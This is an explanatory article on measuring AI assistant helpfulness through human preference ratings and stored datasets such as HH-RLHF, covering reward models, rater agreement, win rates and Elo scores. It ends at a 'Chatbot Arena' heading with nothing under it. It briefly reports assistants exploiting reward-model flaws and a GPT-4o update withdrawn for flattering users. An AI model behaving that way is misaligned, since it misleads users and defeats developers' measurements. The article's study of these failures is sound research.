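# Measuring how helpful an AI assistant is: human preference ratings and fixed datasets such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF

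## What helpfulness means and the two ways to measure it

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that responds to prompts in ordinary language. A prompt may be a question, an instruction, or a document with a note on what to do with it. Developers want to know how helpful the responses are so that they can decide, for example, which of two versions to release. The two main ways to measure this are to ask people to rate or compare the assistant's responses, and to test a model against a stored collection of choices that people made earlier about other responses. The best-known such collection is HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2022.

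Most requests to an assistant have no single right answer, so neither method is much like marking arithmetic. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors sorted the prompts that customers sent to early models from OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. About 46% asked for a new piece of text, such as a story, and another 11% asked for ideas. Question answering and classification, the tasks closest to having an answer key, made up about 18%. One sample prompt, which the researchers wrote to mimic real ones, asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Many different lists would do, and one that suits a 25-year-old nurse may be useless to a 60-year-old accountant. Even a plain factual question leaves open how long the response should be and how much the reader already knows.

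### Working definitions

Most developers use the vocabulary of Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), who proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They say a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, as concisely and efficiently as it can, and asks for details when it needs them. Ideally it goes beyond obedience and also redirects ill-informed requests. For example, someone who wants to build a website in assembly language, a very low-level programming language, may be better served by a different approach. In an appendix they go further and define helpfulness as always trying to do what is in people's best interests, but they leave open whether preferences, idealized preferences or wellbeing should count. They call all their criteria "at least somewhat subjective" and leave responsibility for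 the definition with whoever deploys the assistant.

OpenAI needed a definition of "helpful" that contractors could apply. For InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that learned from human choices, Ouyang and colleagues defined it as following instructions and inferring the intention behind them. They told contractors to favour a response that answers the question the person meant to ask, even if the person asked it badly, and to mark down rambling. Where a prompt was ambiguous, the researchers relied on the contractors' judgment.

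When Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected HH-RLHF for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they deliberately left "helpful" undefined. They wanted to test training techniques, so they let crowdworkers (people doing small paid tasks online) interpret the word largely as they saw fit, though they did tell them that lying isn't helpful. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. They collected choices about harmlessness separately. The two qualities can conflict, as when a response helps someone plan a robbery, and models trained mainly to judge one did much worse than chance at judging the other.

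Developers' definitions have since grown more demanding. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It defines helpfulness as attending to a person's immediate request, the goal behind it and standards the person would never think to mention (someone who wants a bug fixed probably doesn't want the code rewritten in another language), while respecting the person's own decisions and caring about their long-term wellbeing. It rejects "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" as an account of helpfulness. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI likewise wants models to go beyond specific instructions and understand human intentions and values. Helpfulness in this sense is harder to measure than instruction-following because a judge would need to know a good deal about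 the person asking.

### Four things "helpful" can refer to

Here, a user is someone who asks for help for their own purposes, and a rater is someone a developer pays or recruits to judge responses. When people call a response helpful, they may mean that it pleases a rater, pleases the user, is correct and complete, or leaves the user better off. Often all four are true at once, and then it hardly matters which one a developer measures.

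Raters and users can disagree because the rater usually didn't write the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors may have misread what customers wanted, and 7.9% of their test prompts are labeled as having unclear intent. Even a clear prompt can leave out context that the user has. For example, a rater who sees a request for a polite email to a landlord knows nothing about the landlord. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers reduced this problem by writing their own prompts before judging the responses, but someone paid to make up a request doesn't have to use the result.

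Raters can also prefer a response that is incorrect. Bai and colleagues asked for honest responses as well as helpful ones, but they didn't expect much fact-checking. Their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking on them.

Another example comes from a test pair that Anthropic researchers wrote about how US presidential elections work. One response apologises for not knowing and suggests trying Google. The other is a fluent account of the Electoral College that gives the number of electors as 270 and the votes needed to win as 250, when the correct numbers are 538 and 270. The researchers had labelled the apology as better, but the model that Bai and colleagues had trained to predict crowdworkers' choices gave the wrong account a much higher score. This is weaker evidence about people than the broken links,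 because the score is only a prediction of what people would choose, and Bai and colleagues describe the better responses in such pairs as honest but unhelpful. Still, a developer who looked only at the score would have picked the response that misinforms the user.

A response can even be correct and welcome without leaving the user better off. Someone trying to learn programming may be delighted with a working program and learn nothing from it. Conversely, frank criticism of a business plan can annoy the person who asked for it but save them a lot of money.

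A rating directly measures the approval of whoever gives it, whether that is a user or a separate rater. Inferring correctness or benefit from a rating requires other evidence, such as a check of the facts or of what users managed to do afterwards.

### One prompt, two methods

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to several language models. Somebody asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model, gave only the name Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018. OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking the latest sources, since political positions change. The person preferred GPT-4's response.

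Suppose a developer wants to know how helpful a new assistant is. To measure this with ratings, the developer puts the question about the president to the new assistant and an older one, shows a rater both responses, and records which one the rater prefers. The developer repeats this with several hundred prompts, and the share of comparisons the new assistant wins is its win rate. Raters can also score each response separately, for instance from 1 to 7. In both methods, a person reads the new assistant's own responses.

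A fixed preference dataset is a stored collection of prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one a person preferred. In the PRISM pair, the Ramaphosa response is the chosen response and the Zuma response is the rejected one. The developer has a model score both responses without showing it the record, then checks whether the chosen one scores higher. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which it does. This requires no new human judgments, and the new assistant never answers the question about the president. Pair accuracy measures how well a model recognises the responses that people preferred, which is a different skill from writing such responses. To use the stored choices to score new responses, developers need another model, which they usually already have because they build it to train the assistant.

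### From human choices to a trained assistant

Developers collect preference data mostly for training, and measurement is a by-product. The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on comparisons because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone have no single correct version to imitate. Askell and colleagues found that when quality came in degrees, as with summaries, models trained on comparisons were much better at picking out the better text than models trained to imitate good examples. There was little difference when the text could only pass or fail, as with computer code run against tests.

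From the comparisons the developer trains a reward model, which Bai and colleagues call a preference model. It is a language model altered so that it takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Only the differences between these numbers matter. If response A has the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

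Equal scores give a 50% probability that the person prefers response A, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. For each pair, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. With a lead of 1 for A, the error is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so confident mistakes produce the largest errors. Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change any prediction, so a reward of 4 doesn't show by itself how good a response is.

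The assistant then generates responses to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the assistant drifts far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the assistant tends to learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, so its scores go up while its responses don't improve. Ouyang and colleagues got large gains with this method. Their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and preferred even a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the full-sized GPT-3.

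Human choices are used both to train the assistant and to grade it, so a developer who isn't careful will measure little more than how well the assistant learned to satisfy the preferences it was trained on. To test how much this matters, Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, trained an assistant against one of them and scored its responses with both. The two scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the assistant higher scores than the independent one did. An assistant's score from its own reward model can therefore be inflated. Holding back some of the data is enough to reveal this inflation, but not a preference that all the raters share. If they all favour confident prose, both halves of the data will reflect that preference, and both reward models will learn it.

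### What each method gives up

With fresh ratings, people judge the assistant's actual responses to prompts that the developer can choose to match what users currently want. But the developer has to pay people for every comparison, and pay them again for the next version. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most comparisons. The result also depends on who gives the ratings. Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers say explicitly that they aligned their model to this group's stated preferences, not to "human values" in a broader sense.

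Repeating a comparison with human raters may also give a different number. When Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare models similar to ones Anthropic had tested before, they found smaller gaps between the models. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models generated text. They also thought that the mix of crowdworkers might have changed, or that the crowdworkers might have come to expect more after working with better models in the meantime.

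A fixed dataset mostly avoids those problems. Scoring takes some computing time, and two laboratories that run the same model on the same pairs in the same way should get the same figure, even five years apart. But the developer gets no direct human judgment of the new assistant. The responses in HH-RLHF come from models that Anthropic had in early 2022 or before, so errors typical of current assistants may rarely appear in it. Reward models trained on such data can fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Bai and colleagues suggest that this explains the failure on the election question, where a person had written the wrong answer but the reward model had been trained only on responses written by models.

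The choices also become outdated. The HH-RLHF choices reflect what a group of crowdworkers thought helpful in 2022, even if a developer now means something else by the word. In the PRISM pair, the Ramaphosa response will still be marked as chosen after South Africa has a new president.

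## Collecting ratings: who judges, which prompts and which question

A win rate of 70% means little unless you know who judged the responses, what the prompts were and what the raters thought they were judging. Developers have to decide all of this before they collect any ratings. Ouyang and colleagues published most of their choices for InstructGPT, including the wording of the instructions, so this section uses their evaluation as a worked example. Their procedure is still a useful template, although the models are long obsolete.

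### Whose prompts

Customers had typed the test prompts into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models. The researchers removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one customer, and split the collection by customer, so that nobody supplied prompts for both training and testing. Otherwise the test might have contained lightly edited copies of training prompts. The final test set had 3,196 prompts, fewer than two per customer on average.

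It's easier to pay people to invent prompts, but invented prompts can differ a lot from real ones. Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, studied a cooking and DIY assistant that was open to all Alexa users in the United States. The users' spoken or typed messages averaged 2.9 words, and only 8.8% of interactions involved anything complex, such as replacing an ingredient. In a dataset where crowdworkers played the users, the figures were 12.8 words and 47.5%. Real users were also uncooperative in about 17% of interactions (for instance, they asked a recipe assistant to play music), while crowdworkers hardly ever were.

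Real prompts have biases too. OpenAI's early customers came from a waiting list that started with its own employees, so they were not typical of the public. The test prompts they supplied had also been written for early versions of InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results barely changed.

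The difficulty of the prompts also affects the score. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from conversations in which users of a Chinese assistant had disliked the original response. A reward model rated 46% of nine newer models' responses to these prompts as good, compared with 69% to 84% on three public sets of English prompts. The change of language may explain part of the gap, but developers should expect lower scores when they test only on past failures than when they test on easy requests.

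### Who judges

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, which supply freelance workers. Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked several responses to the same prompt, and wrote their own responses to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and a score of about 6 out of 7 on the written responses, which they graded themselves. They also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. Those who passed got training and a chat room where they could ask the researchers about difficult cases.

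This kind of screening removes careless raters, but it also selects people who share the researchers' taste. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their own preferences shaped the model through the instructions and the chat room. As a check, they hired a second group of raters without a screening test and didn't use their choices in training. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. So the model hadn't merely learned the quirks of the raters who trained it, although both groups came from the same two companies.

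### What to ask, and with what instructions

The raters' instructions defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" with examples and explained how to handle conflicts between them. In the final evaluation, truthfulness and harmlessness usually took priority over helpfulness. A rater could favour a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, the instructions suggested that raters ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

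When collecting InstructGPT's training data, the researchers told labelers to put helpfulness first. The published win rates come from later evaluations, whose rules often put other qualities above helpfulness, so they measure overall preference rather than helpfulness alone.

Instructions to raters can have side effects. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, even though the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to hedge partly because they told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts. They also generally told raters to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge. This is sensible, but it removes some of the prompts on which a bad response is hardest to spot.

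Developers can also let raters decide what makes a response good. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, gave participants no guidelines on this because they wanted to record how people differ. Strict instructions make more sense when the developer has a particular quality in mind.

Asking raters about several qualities doesn't guarantee a separate measurement of each. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had people talk to two models at once and then compare them on five questions. Participants declared a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. Either the models were about equally trustworthy, or nothing came up that would reveal a difference, which seems likely to me in a chat about cooking or sports.

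Raters may also form one overall impression and let it shape their scores for every quality, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found a strong halo effect when people rated transcripts of other people's conversations with assistants that recommend products or films. Averaged over several raters, scores for usefulness and satisfaction were moderately reliable, while scores for rapport and humanness were much less reliable.

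Narrow factual questions are a partial remedy. Besides an overall judgment, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters for yes/no labels on specific faults, such as failing to follow the instruction, breaking an explicit constraint or making up facts. On tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%, a difference that an overall preference would have hidden. But most of the other faults were too rare for the researchers to find a statistically significant difference. They had also tried asking whether a response was "potentially harmful", but gave up because raters had to guess how somebody would use the text.

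### Scores, choices and thumbs

Ouyang and colleagues had raters compare responses and also score each one from 1 to 7. Scores show how good each assistant is, as well as which is better. Two assistants that average 2 are both bad, even if one usually beats the other. But people use scales differently. If one rater gives an ordinary response a 4 and another gives it a 6, an assistant can gain two points just by being assigned the second rater. Having each rater score both assistants mostly removes this problem. Coarse scales also produce ties. In a check on only 30 pairs, Hong and colleagues found that scoring each response separately from 1 to 4 produced ties in 60% of the pairs.

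Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem of strict and lenient raters because the same person judges both responses. But they don't record how much better one response is, or how good either one is. A rater who would give two responses 7 and 6 makes the same choice as one who would give them 7 and 1, or 2 and 1. A person may also choose inconsistently, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even qualified evaluators often contradicted themselves in this way when the responses were complex and good.

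Ranking several responses at once saves reading time. For training data, Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine responses to a prompt. Ranking four responses yields 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, but those 36 provide less information than 36 separate judgments because they all depend on one person's reading of one prompt.

Kirk and colleagues had people rate responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. They argued that a slider captures how strongly someone prefers a response, and that a researcher can turn scores into rankings but not rankings into scores. They accept that the slider requires more thought, adds noise and makes one person's ratings harder to compare with another's.

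A thumbs up or down comes from an actual user and costs almost nothing to collect, but few users give one. In 40,000 conversations, Hong and colleagues found 65 explicit dislikes, or 0.16%. Users complained in words 199 times and repeated a request 10,337 times, though people also repeat requests for reasons other than dissatisfaction. The few who rate are also unusual. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), people respond when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. The paper cites one deployed system where raw feedback gave a quality estimate of 34%, compared with 83% after correction.

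For example, suppose 90% of 10,000 responses are good, one satisfied user in 1,000 clicks thumbs up, and one dissatisfied user in 50 clicks thumbs down. The developer gets 9 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, so the assistant appears to please 31% of its users. If a new version raises the share of good responses to 95%, the apparent figure rises to about 49%. Both figures are far too low, though they correctly show an improvement. Even that is reliable only if people's clicking habits stay the same. Ratings can also be biased in the assistant's favour. Ferreira and colleagues' assistant asked for a rating at the end of each conversation and got one 16.7% of the time. The ratings clustered at 1 and 5, and most were favourable.

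A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also doesn't record the user's reason. In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, then began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

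### What InstructGPT's raters preferred

For their main measure, Ouyang and colleagues compared every model with the same baseline, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that they had trained to imitate responses that contractors wrote. They chose this baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. Against a very weak baseline, every decent model would win nearly every comparison, so the win rates would hardly differ.

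The largest InstructGPT beat the baseline 73.4 ± 2% of the time (the ± figures are 95% margins of error). Its win rate against GPT-3 of the same size fell from 85 ± 3% to 71 ± 4% when the researchers added carefully chosen examples to the start of GPT-3's prompts to get it to follow instructions. Much of the original lead came from using GPT-3 in a way that didn't suit it, so a win rate has to be read alongside how well the losing model was set up.

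The researchers also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. The FLAN model beat the baseline only 29.8 ± 2% of the time and the T0 model 26.8 ± 2%, where 50% would mean the models were equally good. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to public collections favouring tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas, and to the collections lacking the variety of real requests. The baseline also had some advantage because it had learned from responses written by contractors on the same project. The result comes from 2022 models, so it is little guide to today's training data, but it did show that training on gradable tasks could leave a model poor at what customers asked for.

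### What an agreement rate implies

InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and the held-out raters 77.3 ± 1.3%. Raters choosing at random between two responses would agree 50% of the time. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

To see what such figures imply, suppose that one response in each pair really is better and that every rater independently picks it with probability $q$. Two raters agree if both are right, which has probability $q^2$, or both are wrong, which has probability $(1-q)^2$. The agreement rate $a$ is therefore

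$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

taking the solution in which raters do better than chance. An agreement rate of 72.6% gives a $q$ of about 84%, and 77.3% gives about 87%. Raters who disagree on more than a quarter of pairs may thus each be right about five times in six.

On these assumptions, even a perfect judge would match a single InstructGPT rater only 84% of the time. Rater errors also pull win rates towards 50%. If an assistant's responses are truly better on 70% of prompts, raters with a $q$ of 84% will prefer them on about 63%. Taking the majority vote of three raters raises the chance of a correct judgment to about 93%, but most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater.

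The assumptions are generous, because if raters share a blind spot, such as not checking links, they will agree on wrong answers. Pairs also vary in difficulty. Suppose everyone sees which response is better on 45% of pairs, while on the other 55% neither is better and people choose at random. Agreement would again be about 72.5%, yet nobody would have made a mistake. The 84% is better treated as an upper limit on accuracy than as an estimate.

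Disagreement between raters is error when one of them is wrong about something that has a correct answer. A rater who prefers a response with an invented court case will probably switch after looking the case up. When two people know all the relevant facts and one still wants a brisk response and the other a gentle one, they differ in taste. Adding raters then shows more precisely how opinion divides, but it doesn't bring the result closer to a correct answer. Kirk and colleagues found that people gave different ratings even when they had asked nearly identical questions. One group of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants, and rater training would not and should not make them agree.

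A developer can investigate by having several people judge the same pairs, asking for reasons, and showing some pairs to the same person again later. People who reverse their own choices are probably careless or facing a near tie. Expertise doesn't always help. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts comparing AI-written research reports agreed only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a $q$ of 70%.

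### When the rater isn't the user

Raters can agree closely with one another and still know little about what users thought. Ouyang and colleagues couldn't measure how often their contractors misread a customer's intention, because the customers never rated the responses.

Ferreira and colleagues took 100 conversations that users had rated, 20 at each level from 1 to 5, and asked three outsiders to rate the transcripts from the user's perspective. The outsiders' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.70 with one another but only 0.24 with the users' own ratings, where 1 means that two people put the conversations in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

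The researchers also counted ratings of 3 to 5 as positive and 1 or 2 as negative. On this measure, the outsiders agreed with one another 80% of the time and with users 61% of the time. Because of how the sample was drawn, 60 of the 100 users had given a positive rating, so an outsider who called every conversation positive would have agreed with users 60% of the time.

Ferreira and colleagues think the outsiders applied stricter standards, since they gave an average of 2.7 and users gave 3.4. The like-for-like difference is probably smaller, because users' ratings must average 3.0 in a sample with 20 conversations at each rating level. The 3.4 matches the average for all 5,000 or so rated conversations. Strictness couldn't explain the low rank correlation anyway, because lowering every rating by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. The user knew whether the recipe was the one they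 wanted and how long they had waited in the kitchen, and little of that is in a transcript.

Hong and colleagues found a smaller gap. Three people with years of experience in customer service call centres predicted whether users had liked or disliked a response, and were right 68%, 74% and 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Each judged only 50 cases. Both studies concern particular products, and users' ratings are noisy, but the results give little reason to assume that raters who agree with each other will also agree with users.

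### How much depends on who is asked

Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to show how preferences vary between people. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, then held up to about six conversations on subjects they chose, some deliberately about values or controversies. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each response and continued with their favourite. This produced 8,011 conversations, each linked to a profile of the person who judged it.

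The models' rankings varied with who the participants were and what they discussed. Compared with their overall positions, Google's palm-2 fell four places among participants in the United States, llama-7b fell seven among those in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven among those in Africa. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, and claude-2 did the reverse. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because random groups of 100 participants also produced noticeably different rankings. The researchers had told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, so the rankings may not apply to longer responses.

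In the US sample, even the most popular model had at most a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four or so on offer. In simulations by Kirk and colleagues, a model chosen for everyone by men alone tended to be worse for the rest of the population than one chosen by a representative group of the same size.

Petrova and colleagues, who work at the recruitment company Prolific, ran a larger study of 28 models with 23,404 participants in the United States and United Kingdom. Age made the most difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's magistral-medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over; in Britain it went from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a small change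 in opinion could move them several places. Still, three quarters of the InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey were under 35, and a group that young could easily favour a different model than older users would.

Petrova and colleagues weighted their results to match census figures, which corrects for having too many people of one age, ethnicity or political group, but not for differences that nobody recorded. How participants are recruited can also affect the results. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found that reward models trained on another preference dataset did much worse at predicting unseen choices by less-educated participants. Nearly all of those participants had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so it's hard to tell whether education or the recruitment method was responsible.

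Experts and laypeople can differ from each other more than any of these groups do. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) re-examines a collection of summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. The two panels' ratings had almost no correlation. The paper also reports scores from a judge model, which is a language model that grades responses in place of a person. Its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that had written the summaries, while the crowdworkers' ratings depended mostly on which article was being summarised and so are of little use to someone choosing a system.

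The gap was narrower for emotional support. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reported agreement between experts of 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 on three qualities of a supportive response, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between laypeople, on a somewhat different statistic, was 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08. But agreement between the laypeople's average ratings and the experts' average was 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41, so pooling several lay opinions recovered much of the expert view. Experts are better judges of whether advice is sound, but a developer who wants to know whether it would comfort anxious people would do better to ask them.

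## Turning ratings into a score with a margin of error

Suppose raters compared a new assistant with an older one 400 times and preferred the new one 240 times. The new assistant's win rate is 240/400, or 60%. A second batch of 400 comparisons would probably give a slightly different figure, so the developer should publish a margin of error as well. If the comparisons are independent of one another, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of a win rate $p$ from $n$ comparisons is

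$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In this example, the standard error is 2.45 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 55% to 65%. If the developer repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the win rate that unlimited comparisons of the same kind would give. The interval accounts only for chance. If the prompts are unlike what users ask, or the raters are all swayed by confident prose, the true figure for users could easily lie outside it.

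### How many comparisons are enough

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many. Detecting a small lead therefore takes many comparisons. Developers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real lead (a "power" of 80%) and accept a 5% risk of seeing one when the assistants are equally good. Meeting both standards takes about 190 comparisons if the true win rate is 60%, about 780 if it is 55%, and about 4,900 if it is 52%.

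Rater errors increase the number of comparisons needed because they pull win rates towards 50%. If an assistant's responses were truly better on 55% of prompts, and each rater were right 84% of the time, as estimated for InstructGPT's raters, they would prefer its responses only about 53.4% of the time. The developer would then need about 1,700 comparisons instead of 780.

The calculation also assumes that each choice provides fresh information, which is doubtful when a few people make most of them. At one stage of Anthropic's 2022 project, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data, according to Bai and colleagues. Someone who likes bulleted lists will tend to favour whichever assistant writes more of them, so their twentieth choice is partly predictable from the first nineteen. If each rater makes $m$ choices, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two choices by the same rater,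 then $n$ choices are worth only about

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 raters making 20 choices each, a correlation of just 0.05 reduces 400 choices to the equivalent of 205, and the interval widens from 55–65% to about 53–67%. In the extreme case where every rater always picks the same assistant, the developer has 20 opinions, and the interval runs from about 39% to 81%.

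Developers rarely know $\rho$, but they can avoid estimating it by resampling whole raters. They draw 20 raters at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and compute the win rate from all the choices those raters made. They repeat this about a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the win rates gives an interval that reflects differences between raters, though only approximately, because 20 raters is a small sample. If several raters judged each prompt, developers also need to account for the shared prompts.

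### Ties

Raters often can't choose, and how the developer counts these ties can change the result. Suppose the new assistant wins 200 comparisons, loses 120 and ties 80. If the developer drops the ties, its win rate is 200/320, or 62.5%. If each tie counts as half a win, it is 240/400, or 60%. Both figures are valid, but the first describes only the cases where the rater had a preference, so it can make a trivial difference look large. With 8 wins, 2 losses and 390 ties, dropping the ties gives a win rate of 80%, while counting them as half wins gives just under 51%.

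Bai and colleagues left out ties and any comparison where the crowdworker chose the weakest available strength of preference. The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena has instead split ties between the two assistants. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this method that counts a win as two wins and a tie as one win plus one loss. For two assistants, this gives the same result as counting a tie as half a win. Publishing the numbers of wins, losses and ties is safest because readers can then do either calculation.

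### From win rates to Elo points

Win rates become awkward when there are more than two assistants. One that wins 70% of its comparisons against weak opponents may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong ones. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each assistant a single score. It uses the same formula as a reward model, except that the scores belong to whole assistants instead of individual responses. A computer searches for the set of scores that makes the recorded choices most probable. Developers often then convert the scores to Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess, by multiplying them by $400/\ln 10$, or about 174. With $R$ for a score in Elo points, the formula becomes

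$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A positive difference means A is ahead. Bai and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, so anyone using their version has to subtract in the opposite order. A win rate of $p$ corresponds to a lead of $400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$ Elo points. The 60% win rate in the first example is a lead of about 70 points, with an interval of 36 to 106.

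| Lead in Elo points | Expected win rate | Comparisons needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | about 9,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 2,400 |
| 50 | 57% | about 380 |
| 100 | 64% | about 100 |
| 200 | 76% | about 27 |

The model can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A leads C by about 141 points and should win about 69% of their comparisons. This requires a chain of comparisons connecting every pair of assistants, and a single number that can describe each assistant's quality. The second condition is only approximately true. Liu and colleagues point out that the basic model assumes the gap between two assistants is the same for every prompt. If A is much better at programming and C is much better at poetry, their relative scores depend on how many people ask for poems.

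### A lead over whom?

As with reward models, only the differences between scores matter, so somebody has to choose a reference point for the scale. Huang and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena fixed the score of one model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. A score of 1,300 on that scale means that people should prefer the assistant to Mixtral about 74% of the time, but it doesn't show whether the assistant is excellent or mediocre.

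The lead also depends on how the developer set up each model. InstructGPT led GPT-3 by about 300 Elo points, but by only about 156 when GPT-3 had a better prompt.

Scores also depend on the settings used to generate text. A language model picks each next word (or part of a word) partly at random, and a common setting called top-p sampling limits it to the more likely options. Bai and colleagues turned top-p sampling off because their newly trained models gave better responses without it, and they think this was the main reason the older models' Elo scores were closer together than in Anthropic's previous study. Raters' expectations can also shift between studies. A developer who wants to know whether this year's assistant beats last year's should therefore have the same raters compare both now, instead of subtracting an old score from a new one.

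A score measured against human writers is still relative. Bai and colleagues hired writers through Upwork to compose conversations with a near-ideal assistant. They removed the writers' last response, had their own models generate 17 replacements, and used the one their reward model ranked in the middle. Crowdworkers preferred the response from the model trained to be helpful and harmless over the writers' response about 57% of the time (56% in the paper's more detailed account), a lead of nearly 50 Elo points. They preferred the response from the model trained only for helpfulness 51% of the time, a lead of 7 points.

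Bai and colleagues warned against reading much into this result. They thought many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions" and doubted that anyone would get much practical value from asking an assistant for help in these ways. They expected a skilled human assistant working over chat to be considerably more useful than their models. Taking the middle response also removed the models' worst ones, which users would sometimes see. Some of the models' mistakes were also hard to spot, such as a slightly wrong etymology of "gaol" that most readers would have to look up to correct. Still, the result suggests that crowdworkers found the models' responses about as appealing as the writers' on easy prompts.

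### Chatbot Arena

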